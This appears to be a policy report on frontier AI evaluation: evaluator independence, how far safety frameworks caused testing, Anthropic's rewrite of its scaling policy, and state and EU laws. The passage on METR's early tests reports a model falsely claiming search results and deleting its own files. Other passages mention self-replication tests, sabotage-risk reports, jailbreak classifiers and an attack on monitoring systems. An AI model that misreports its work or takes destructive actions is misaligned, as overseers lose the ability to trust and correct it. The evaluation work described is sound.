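Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluation but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

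On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day.

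Accenture seems to fail the second condition. According to TechInformed, Accenture and Anthropic had already formed a joint business group that was to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic says the two companies are also developing products together for heavily regulated industries. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but if its AI business, Faculty, reported a serious fault in Claude, that could hurt a product Accenture recommends to its own clients.

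Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but for now Anthropic itself pays Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, many times what METR has raised. The partnership is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. More clients would make Accenture less reliant on any one of them, but it would still have an interest in selling Claude.

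METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. The connections are real, as Karnofsky's career shows, but METR's review of the August report is some evidence that they have not made METR deferential to Anthropic.

It is less clear who pays for the other three assessments at OpenAI. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but helping OpenAI debug its models is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

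### The case against outside evaluation

Better contracts would not satisfy an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on artificial superintelligence. Writing before the embedding agreements, the adviser argued that outside evaluation does harm and should receive no further investment. The adviser considered evaluation useful only if laws required independent audits and forced companies to act on bad results. Apollo itself lists both conditions among the assumptions in its account of how its work would reduce risk. The adviser wrote that no such laws existed and that no company had ever had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. The adviser also argued that evaluation drew talent and money away from campaigning for those laws.

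The adviser's second objection is that outside evaluation reverses the burden of proof. Many leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so a company that wants to build more powerful systems ought to show that they are safe. Instead, development continues unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and governments do that work, often without charging the company. As the British institute acknowledges, their evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe.

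The third objection is that evaluators are not independent. Companies decide whether evaluators get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Staff move between companies and evaluators, and the adviser says insiders have admitted that they cannot criticise a company publicly without risking their access. Public partnerships with respected evaluators then improve the company's reputation.

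One of several readers who replied pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and said that evaluators' work had often helped to get such laws passed and taken seriously. Another argued that lawmakers find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist, because the law then only has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. The first reader also addressed the burden of proof, replying that people who want a new law normally have to make the case for it. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that their products work, but that rule followed decades of weaker regulation and a public scandal.

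A reader more sympathetic to the adviser worried instead that if an evaluator accurately reports that today's model cannot cause a catastrophe, officials may relax when they should be preparing for the next model.

The claim that no relevant laws exist was too strong, but partly right. A law that requires a company to publish a framework does not necessarily require an outside audit, or any action if the audit goes badly. The autumn 2026 agreements are also voluntary. The American order that suspended access to an Anthropic model shows that a state can act on a dangerous capability, but it does not show that an outside evaluator's report can force a state to act. The reply about existing testers is stronger as an argument about the future, because a legislature could hardly require audits of frontier developers if nobody had ever carried one out, and METR's team at Anthropic is now learning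 how to do so.

It is hard to tell whether evaluation has crowded out regulation, because nobody knows what the people who work on evaluation and fund it would have done otherwise. METR has at least addressed regulation. It commented on proposed American reporting rules for AI developers in 2024, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and the wider risks from AI agents. But although Amodei had proposed outside evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development, CNA reports that AI companies promote them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down, which is close to what the adviser feared.

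Risk reports have partly returned the burden of proof to AI companies. When Anthropic publishes an argument about how much risk its models pose and METR looks for faults in it, the company has to make its case first, to an informed critic. That is useful, but the company can continue without convincing METR, as its decision on Mythos 5.2 showed. The adviser wanted the critic's doubts to be enough to stop the company.

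The weakest part of the adviser's claim about independence is the prediction that evaluators will stay silent. METR helped investigate OpenAI's most embarrassing incident, published what it found, testified about it to the Senate, and signed a new agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later. An evaluator can evidently criticise a developer and keep some access, though the developer still decides how much. METR had asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the new agreement does not cover such incidents.

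## How much would exist without frameworks

Frameworks could have caused nearly all of the growth in dangerous-capability testing since September 2023, or hardly any of it. For any part of today's capacity, there are four possibilities:

- Without frameworks, it would not exist.
- It would exist, but it would have come later.
- It would have taken another form, for example by covering other dangers or feeding into other decisions.
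- It would be much the same.

Choosing among them is hard because of overdetermination, which means that several causes were at work and each would have been enough by itself, so the outcome didn't depend on any one of them. For example, a company might hire a virologist because its framework requires a biology test, when a government request would have led it to hire one a few months later anyway. The framework caused the hire, but only made it happen a few months earlier.

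The comparison must also hold everything else constant. Without frameworks, GPT-4 would still have alarmed governments in 2023, and METR would still have had the idea of tying tests to promises, but no company would have agreed to it.

### Testing before September 2023

Developers, METR and the British taskforce had all begun work before the first framework, and METR's early tests show how much evaluators could already do. Barnes was already looking for people to help evaluate language models in July 2022, fourteen months before Anthropic published its policy (*Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, 2022). By early 2023 she was explaining her method to an audience in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, 2023).

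Her team wrote software that let a language model run commands on a server and pass subtasks to copies of itself. They tested models on the steps needed to copy themselves and acquire resources. In one task, the model had to improve this software by adding a note of how much more text the model could take in. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, started reasonably by searching for the relevant code. The search found nothing, but the model said it had found matches and wrote a summary of them. On other occasions it deleted the files it was running on.

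This elicitation was already fairly modern. The team trained models to use the tools, and corrected some of their mistakes to see whether they would then succeed or fail in a new way. Staff also played the fraud victims, since they could not let a model cheat real people, and they often had to judge whether the model had completed a task. Barnes acknowledged that this made the tests expensive and subjective. She wanted to do more on biological weapons and on models that influence large numbers of people, but her team lacked the capacity.

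So the method came before the frameworks, though on a very small scale. But the two were not clearly separate, because METR helped invent frameworks and had something like them in mind from early on. In a 2022 recruiting notice, METR said it wanted to create measurements that developers could make commitments around. Its example was a promise that once a model reached a certain capability, the developer would not train a larger one until that model also met a standard of alignment. Frameworks follow the same basic logic, and the first company to publish one did so about a year after the notice.

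Barnes also had a plan for getting such promises adopted. Evaluators would write good standards, persuade some friendly developers to sign up, and then ask governments to make the finished standards mandatory. Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, advised her project. When METR published its proposal in September 2023, it credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

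Tests therefore had some influence on frameworks. A company that tests a lot and has a framework may have adopted the framework partly because evaluators wanted their tests to affect companies' decisions. But people may also have built tests before any company had a framework because they hoped companies would adopt frameworks, and comparing dates would miss that effect.

Barnes's team at METR was building tests without knowing whether any company would sign up to a safety standard, and would probably have carried on for some time if every company had refused. METR said on the project's early website that it wasn't sure whether it would establish safety standards and was only exploring the idea "preliminarily". Barnes told her audience that the team would learn a lot from pushing for a standard, even if it could not be confident of success.

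It is harder to say how much the testing would have grown without frameworks. In December 2023, three months after the first framework, METR was asking outsiders for difficult tasks to test AI agents on, and by May 2024 it was hiring engineers for a new project on AI research. Frameworks may have prompted this expansion, but it also followed GPT-4, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit, which all came within about eight months of one another. The dates are good evidence that frameworks did not start the testing, but they don't show how much of its growth was due to frameworks.

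### Do stronger frameworks mean more testing?

If frameworks cause testing, developers with strong ones should test more than similar developers with weak ones or none. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it published the first framework and has reported some of the most demanding tests. The five companies that METR names as partners in its pilot risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) all have frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which took no part in METR's tests of their models, were not among the twelve companies that published frameworks.

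But these companies differ in much more than their frameworks. Leaders who worry about catastrophic risk are likely to both write a stricter policy and spend more on tests. The largest developers also have more money, more capable models and more attention from governments. Companies with frameworks may also publish more of their results, which makes them look more diligent than a competitor that tests in private.

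Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these differences. Before it had a framework, Anthropic spent six months on a single biology project. By 2025 its red team was reporting on four model releases in a year. But by then Anthropic was also larger and the models it sold were more dangerous, so it had other reasons to test more.

The Seoul commitment offers a better comparison because it set a deadline from outside, so a company that published a framework to meet it may not have cared much about testing beforehand. If frameworks produce testing by themselves, testing should have increased at such companies soon after they published. Meta and xAI both signed in Seoul, but a few months after they published frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found no reported uplift trial at either company. The evidence is thin and early, but it suggests that a framework increases testing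 less at a company that writes one mainly because others expect it.

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has reached a similar view. He no longer expects the wording of a policy to do much by itself. He thinks some companies adopt a policy, committed staff there use it to do good work, and competitors then come under pressure to match the work that outsiders can see. If so, frameworks and concerned employees achieve more together than either would alone, and comparing companies by the strength of their written policies will not show how much each contributed.

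### What founders, funders and governments say

Founders of evaluation organisations mostly explain their work by talking about the dangers of AI. In her 2023 talk, Barnes said it should be somebody's job to "look at models and decide if they're going to kill us". She presented commitments as a way to make the answer matter. They would reduce the pressure on a developer that feared its rivals would do something dangerous if it held back.

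In 2026 a member of METR's leadership said the organisation's strategy was to keep trying to work out how dangerous present and near-future AI systems are. They said this strategy had stayed broadly the same, although METR might have put more emphasis on conditional commitments in the past. The 2022 recruiting notice supports both points, since it lists understanding the danger and creating measurements for commitments as separate goals.

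Funders mention frameworks even less. When METR announced its grant from the Audacious Project in October 2024, it said it wanted humanity to be informed before anyone develops transformative AI, and it promised to help companies and governments run tests. It came closest to mentioning frameworks when it referred to studying how companies could build such tests into their risk management.

When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, he said companies must share independent test results to prove that their systems posed no risk to national security or safety, TIME reported. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed days later, made developers of the most powerful systems responsible for testing them. TIME treated the companies' frameworks and these official measures as signs of the same enthusiasm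 for testing, but did not say that either caused the other.

None of this is decisive. An announcement about a philanthropic grant might not mention a responsible scaling policy because general readers would not have heard of one. People also seldom know what they would have done otherwise. Anthropic's silence is stronger evidence, because the company had a reason to claim credit when it listed its policy's successes in February 2026. If the policy had been the main reason Anthropic could test its models, the company would probably have said so.

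### Other reasons to build tests

The release of GPT-4 is the best alternative explanation for how quickly testing began. Within eight months, Britain and the United States had both announced testing institutes, when only Anthropic had a framework. Barnes noted in her talk that opinion had started to change even before GPT-4. She said people dismissed those in the field as "ridiculous sci-fi people" much less than they had a few years earlier.

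But alarm fades, and by February 2026 Anthropic thought that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress in Washington. GPT-4 helps explain why so many people wanted tests in 2023, but a policy that requires a company to test every few months better explains why they were still paying for them three years later.

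Philanthropists and the AI safety community helped outside evaluators get started. METR's largest early source of recruits was the community around Redwood Research, which ran training programmes for people entering the field. Three employees and two people on trial came from there, and the team could use Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. None of this depended on a company's policy. Donors would probably have supported an outside evaluator of some size without frameworks, though testing is easier to fund when a company has promised to act on the results.

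A critic of frameworks has argued that the plan drew in far more than that, estimating that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money moved to projects that combined evaluations with commitments. The METR leader replied that only two or three of its current employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. The critic countered that about half of METR's staff were familiar names who had been around the field for years. If correct, the critic's complaint supports the claim that frameworks built capacity, because people who would have done other safety work became evaluators instead. But it doesn't show whether they came for the commitments or for the evaluations, which were attractive by themselves.

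Governments also have security reasons to test AI models, regardless of what companies promise. A nuclear weapons agency wants to know whether a chatbot can help someone build a bomb, and an intelligence agency wants to know whether a model can break into networks. These concerns probably account for most government testing of nuclear and cyber capabilities. They explain tests for scheming much less well, because security agencies did not traditionally work on that danger.

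Commercial demand has the opposite strengths. Businesses that use AI agents want to know whether the agents will damage their systems, so some of Apollo's work would have found customers. Businesses have little reason to pay for a study of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Barnes argued that a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run should spend at least a few percent of that checking whether the result could destroy the world. For a run costing $300 million, 2% would be $6 million, nearly half of the contributions METR received in 2024. The spending makes sense for society but brings the developer no revenue, so a public promise might make a real difference.

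Law is only partly a separate explanation for this testing capacity, because Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped inform the laws that now require them. Politicians noticed the idea early, and METR's September 2023 proposal links to discussions of responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and by a California state senator. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, and that requiring something developers already do is much easier.

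On that view, laws on testing would have come later without frameworks, or would have required something else. The European Union was moving towards compulsory tests anyway, since its AI Act requires makers of particularly powerful models to test them for safety. Crediting frameworks with producing the law while also saying that the law would have produced testing without them would be double counting.

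The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the existing capacity, though they do explain much of the recent pressure for evaluators inside companies. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, within six weeks of the attack becoming public. Investigating an incident that quickly takes an experienced team, and METR could hardly have hired and trained one in that time.

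Together, these causes would have been enough to produce a good deal of testing without frameworks. But none gives a company much reason to test every major model on a schedule or to say in advance what it will do about the results, so the case that frameworks made a difference is strongest for these two practices.

### Karnofsky on resistance to jailbreaks

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's behaviour is Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's policy made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

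Part of his explanation is that researchers prioritized classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he gives more weight to coordination. Someone had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap enough to run. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the system had blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. These people worked in different departments and had other responsibilities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous.

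The policy gave the departments involved a common goal, with the leadership's support. The Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly and heard about decisions that might weaken the defences. Karnofsky thinks that without this, some people would have prioritised the work and others would not, and protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right at once.

Anthropic itself says that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. It had already put classifiers on its public model before it had a framework, so the policy probably affected how strong they became and how consistently the company used them.

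This argument is more convincing for safeguards than for evaluation. Jailbreak resistance was difficult because it burdened many departments and annoyed some customers. A small team can test a model for dangerous knowledge without changing anything that customers see. It needs money, experts and access to the model, but not the agreement of many other departments. Anthropic therefore needed a policy more to get safeguards built than to get its models tested.

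Some of the work on safeguards did create a capacity to test them. Hundreds of people have taken part in Anthropic's programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the company wants to develop automated attacks that outperform all of them combined. Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's 2025 report on whether its protections met the required standard, and found that gathering the evidence in one place showed where the protections were weakest. Staff who later proposed changes to the classifiers were often reminded that they would have to explain those changes in the next update, which gave test results and written evidence some influence over ordinary product decisions.

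The closest he comes to discussing capability tests is his remark that companies have responded to better scores by acknowledging greater risk and investing more in safeguards, "not just by new capability evaluations". He seems to be comparing this with a world in which companies still test their models but respond to worrying results mainly with more tests. That would mean frameworks changed how companies use evaluations more than whether they run them.

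Karnofsky has a stake in the answer. He helped invent frameworks and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He was also defending his revision of the policy, which kept public goals but dropped the commitment to pause, so he had a reason to say that the goals had accounted for most of the policy's effect. In his favour, he volunteers several doubts. He is unsure whether resistance to these jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary kinds of security.

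A framework redirects testing effort as well as adding to it. If it leads a company to spend more on biology tests, some of the specialists and money may come from tests for a danger the framework does not name.

### A head start, in numbers

Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2023 without frameworks, but a simple calculation can show what the answer depends on. The numbers are assumed, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate.

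Suppose that evaluation capacity doubles every T years, and that frameworks brought the whole process forward by d years. Without them, the world would have today only the capacity it actually had d years ago. Capacity has since grown by a factor of 2^(d/T), so the counterfactual share, the part that would be missing, is

1 − 2^(−d/T).

If testing capacity doubles every year, a six-month head start from frameworks accounts for about 29% of current capacity, and a one-year head start accounts for 50%. These shares are smaller if capacity grows more slowly. METR's staff, for instance, took about two and a half years to roughly double.

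| Head start (d) | Share if capacity doubles every year | Share if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 7% |
| 6 months | 29% | 13% |
| 1 year | 50% | 24% |
| 2 years | 75% | 43% |

The answer depends mostly on d, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks the White House pledges and the Bletchley summit would soon have led companies to test regularly might set d at three months. Someone who expects voluntary pledges to lapse unless a company writes them into its own procedures might set it at two years. With a doubling time of one year, the first person would attribute a sixth of today's capacity to frameworks and the second would attribute three quarters, even if they agreed on every documented fact.

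The share of testing capacity that exists because of frameworks also depends on how they affected its growth. If they only gave it a fixed head start, their share stays the same for as long as capacity keeps doubling at the same rate. But if they made capacity grow faster, their share increases over time. Suppose they shortened the doubling time from 18 months to a year. After three years, capacity would be eight times its starting level instead of four, so frameworks would account for half of it. After six years, it would be 64 times instead of 16, and their share would be three quarters.

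A shortage of qualified people would instead shrink the head start, because growth would slow and a late starter could catch up. Opponents of voluntary evaluation argue that it drew effort away from campaigns for compulsory audits. If those campaigns would otherwise have succeeded early, frameworks may even have delayed the testing they were meant to encourage. This is unlikely in the United States, because federal AI safety laws have progressed slowly.

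### What frameworks probably changed

Developers would have had testing teams without frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already started this work, and more capable models would have given them more reason to continue. Frameworks probably made the testing regular sooner and organised it around thresholds. They seem to have sped this up by several months to a year at the leading companies, but that estimate is a judgement based on the order of events and Karnofsky's testimony, and the true figure could be higher. There is little sign so far of an effect at companies that adopted a framework under outside pressure.

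METR would exist without frameworks, and there is no good evidence that Apollo's founding depended on them. Philanthropy explains more of METR's growth than frameworks do, although the two are hard to separate because some donors may have valued METR's influence on company policies. Frameworks clearly changed the kind of work available to outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy now requires a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, an outside review. METR published its review of part of the February 2026 report in May, before such a review was compulsory. Karnofsky hoped the future requirement would signal to potential reviewers that demand was coming. Without frameworks, this kind of work would probably not exist yet, or would exist only where a law required it.

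Government institutes would be much the same. Alarm about GPT-4 and concern for national security were enough to create them, and they would have asked the same large developers for access. The institutes might have had to write more of their own thresholds, and companies might have been less willing to have their safeguards tested.

The incidents of 2026 and the public argument that followed did more than frameworks to give evaluators new access inside companies. Frameworks helped indirectly, because METR's earlier reviews gave Anthropic some experience in showing private evidence to an outsider. That experience alone probably would not have led to employee-level access.

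Frameworks made the most difference to whether test results affect decisions. Companies can delay a dangerous model without a written policy, and some probably would. But the White House pledge only committed companies to testing, and the British institute could only report what it found. When Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4 on inconclusive evidence, it was following a rule it had already published. None of the other causes would reliably have produced such a rule by May 2025. However, a company can withdraw such a rule by rewriting its policy, even if it keeps all its evaluators.

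## What keeps evaluation going when frameworks change

Evaluation capacity is lasting if it survives the loss of the framework that first called for it. The best available case for judging this is Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026 and went on testing its models. It is a weaker test than the definition requires, because Anthropic still has a framework. But the company dropped its implied promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The case therefore shows what happens to testing when a bad result no longer obliges a company to stop.

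### What Anthropic removed

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise always had an exception, which in the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because of these exceptions and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

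Anthropic had started to relax its rules on testing much earlier. Its first policy called for a full round of tests every three months and for using 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 the company moved to a round every six months, or sooner if effective compute had quadrupled. It also replaced the 1% figure with a general duty to match the effort an attacker would make. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

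Anthropic's review of that first year supports this explanation. The company admitted that it finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A strict schedule can evidently use up evaluation capacity as well as build it. But the 1% figure was unusual because frameworks rarely set how much a company must spend on a test, and a general duty is much easier to meet with little effort.

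In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with its references to cyberattacks, and added sabotage by its own models. It dropped its lower threshold for AI research, which a model would have reached by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and kept only a much higher one.

The timing of that last change looks convenient, because two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest models had reached the lower threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year by then, so doubt about these models can't have been its origin. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that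 month, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

### What it added

The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. By 2 April the company had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research and completing an internal report on data retention. Starting research and writing a report are easy to do in five weeks, so this is little evidence of whether the company will meet the harder goals.

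Risk reports matter more for evaluation. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It must describe its tests and their results, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Under the old rules, a measured rise in computing power triggered new tests. Now Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it judges a new model significantly more capable than earlier ones, which gives it more discretion over timing.

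Outside review of these reports is compulsory only if a model has crossed the remaining threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, can decide whether the public version leaves out too much. Since April 2026 the trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

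A change in July made the first condition harder to meet. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would be no faster than before, and Anthropic would not count this as the dramatic acceleration that crosses the threshold. A model would cross it regardless of pace only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. That is a sensible definition of runaway self-improvement, but it is a poor trigger for outside review because a developer that relies on AI for most of its research needs checking at any speed. Karnofsky himself has said that the trigger should ideally come somewhat earlier.

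Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has not yet contained the risk itself and has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has done so. Both conditions depend on knowing what competitors can do. An outside evaluator with access to several developers could supply some of that evidence, but the limits on what evaluators may disclose would make this difficult.

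### Testing since the rewrite

Testing at Anthropic did not decline after the company rewrote its framework. METR's list of updates for March to November 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a report on a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, and a summary of a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5. For the nine months before the rewrite, the list includes one review of an Anthropic report. The list is not a full record of METR's work, and METR's total number of risk assessments was no higher in 2026 than in 2025. METR seems to have examined Anthropic in more depth without testing more models overall.

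METR's two reviews of the August report went beyond what Anthropic's policy automatically required, since Anthropic maintained that no model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said in February that it was running pilots to prepare for compulsory review, and it followed through.

Cybersecurity gives a cleaner comparison because Anthropic removed all references to cyberattacks from its policy. Two months later, the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company networks, and the following month it tested a newer version. Testing for a danger can evidently continue after a framework stops mentioning it, at least when a government has its own reasons to want the results. Outsiders can't check whether the same is true for nuclear weapons, because those results are secret.

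This record is encouraging, but other pressures could also have kept the work going. California's law on frontier AI had taken effect eight weeks before the rewrite. Williams and Freund note that risk reports contain broadly the same information as the quarterly reports due under that law and the safety reports due under the European code of practice. Anthropic would have needed much of this evidence anyway. From July, the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic added to the pressure on every developer to give outsiders access. The rewrite has not yet been in place through a year without such incidents, when a chief executive looking for savings might question paying for tests that no longer affect any decisions.

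The rewrite did weaken the link between results and decisions. Anthropic can now publish a report that finds high risk and still release the model. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause. They still came to accept the new policy after a negative first reaction, because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. But the rule connecting results to decisions was the frameworks' main contribution, and it was also the easiest part to remove.

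### Revisions at other companies

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would copy what Anthropic removed and ignore what it added. OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also put more weight on automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and kept slower expert studies to check them.

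In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to its own framework. A researcher who specialised in testing for persuasion would have lost the backing of one framework and gained that of another. The British institute studied persuasion throughout. Such expertise is more likely to last when several organisations want it for different reasons, even if none is firmly committed to it.

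Neither company's revision led to an obvious fall in testing. OpenAI later rated models as High in biology and cybersecurity, and then Astra as Critical. But five of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had no commitment to full elicitation, so those companies could weaken their tests considerably without changing their policies.

### What the laws require

Laws could keep testing going even if a company lost interest in its framework, but only some existing laws require companies to run tests.

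| Law | Main duty on developers | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclose safety practices; report serious incidents | January 2027 |
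| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit of compliance every year | 2028 |

The European law comes closest to requiring evaluation capacity itself. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses what the law calls systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to keep a safety framework. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could excuse many companies.

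SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk and whether they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

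A company that breaks its own published framework can incur that penalty, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable for the first time. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It can therefore put its more ambitious commitments in the policy, where California can't enforce them, and keep the compliance framework cautious.

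New York's law resembles California's but adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. Its law should create steady work for outside auditors from 2028, but they will check whether developers comply with the state's safeguards, which takes different skills from finding out what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without assessing whether the tests were good.

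Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered some protection in court to developers who obtained a certificate. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Either bill would help make evaluation a recognised profession, but would not require developers to have their models evaluated.

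In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which most of these laws do not require. The accord is voluntary, so it has the same weakness as a framework, but it gives each company a reason not to be the first of the six to stop working with its evaluators.

### From company practice to law

The argument that frameworks last by becoming law rests on Karnofsky's observation that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do. The American laws fit this observation well. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023, and California made publication mandatory two years later. METR reviewed its first risk report from Anthropic in October 2025, and Illinois adopted mandatory audits in 2026. No developer has paused for long under its own policy, and no state requires a long pause. Karnofsky agrees that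 regulation is not close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

Europe is a partial exception. Only a few companies had frameworks when its legislators decided to require developers to evaluate powerful models, though the legislators left the details to a code that drew on company practice. Existing practice may have more influence on how a government describes the testing it wants than on whether it requires testing.

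Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service. She told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law based on them would meet less resistance for that reason. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a standard before Congress acts. This is a practical way to pass a law, but it leads to laws that the largest developers can already satisfy.

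This is why the main worry about this route is that a law could make a weak practice permanent. Once a company can show that it complies, it may see little reason to do more, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less. Anthropic's two separate documents suggest that this has begun. But the state laws require only that a company have a framework, without prescribing any particular test, so it is free to improve its methods. The danger is less that the laws will keep outdated tests in use than that companies will be able to comply with undemanding ones.

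Legislators can also weaken a law after passing it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC believes the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The old act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its replacement doesn't predict what will happen to laws on catastrophic risk. But Colorado took two years to change its law and did so in public, while Anthropic's leaders and board could approve a rewrite of its framework by themselves.

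### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could do the most to strengthen or cap these requirements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by licensed independent verification organisations. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to propose or finalise several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks and the terms of the verifiers' licences, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Minimum requirements would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which let each company decide how much its framework commits it to do.

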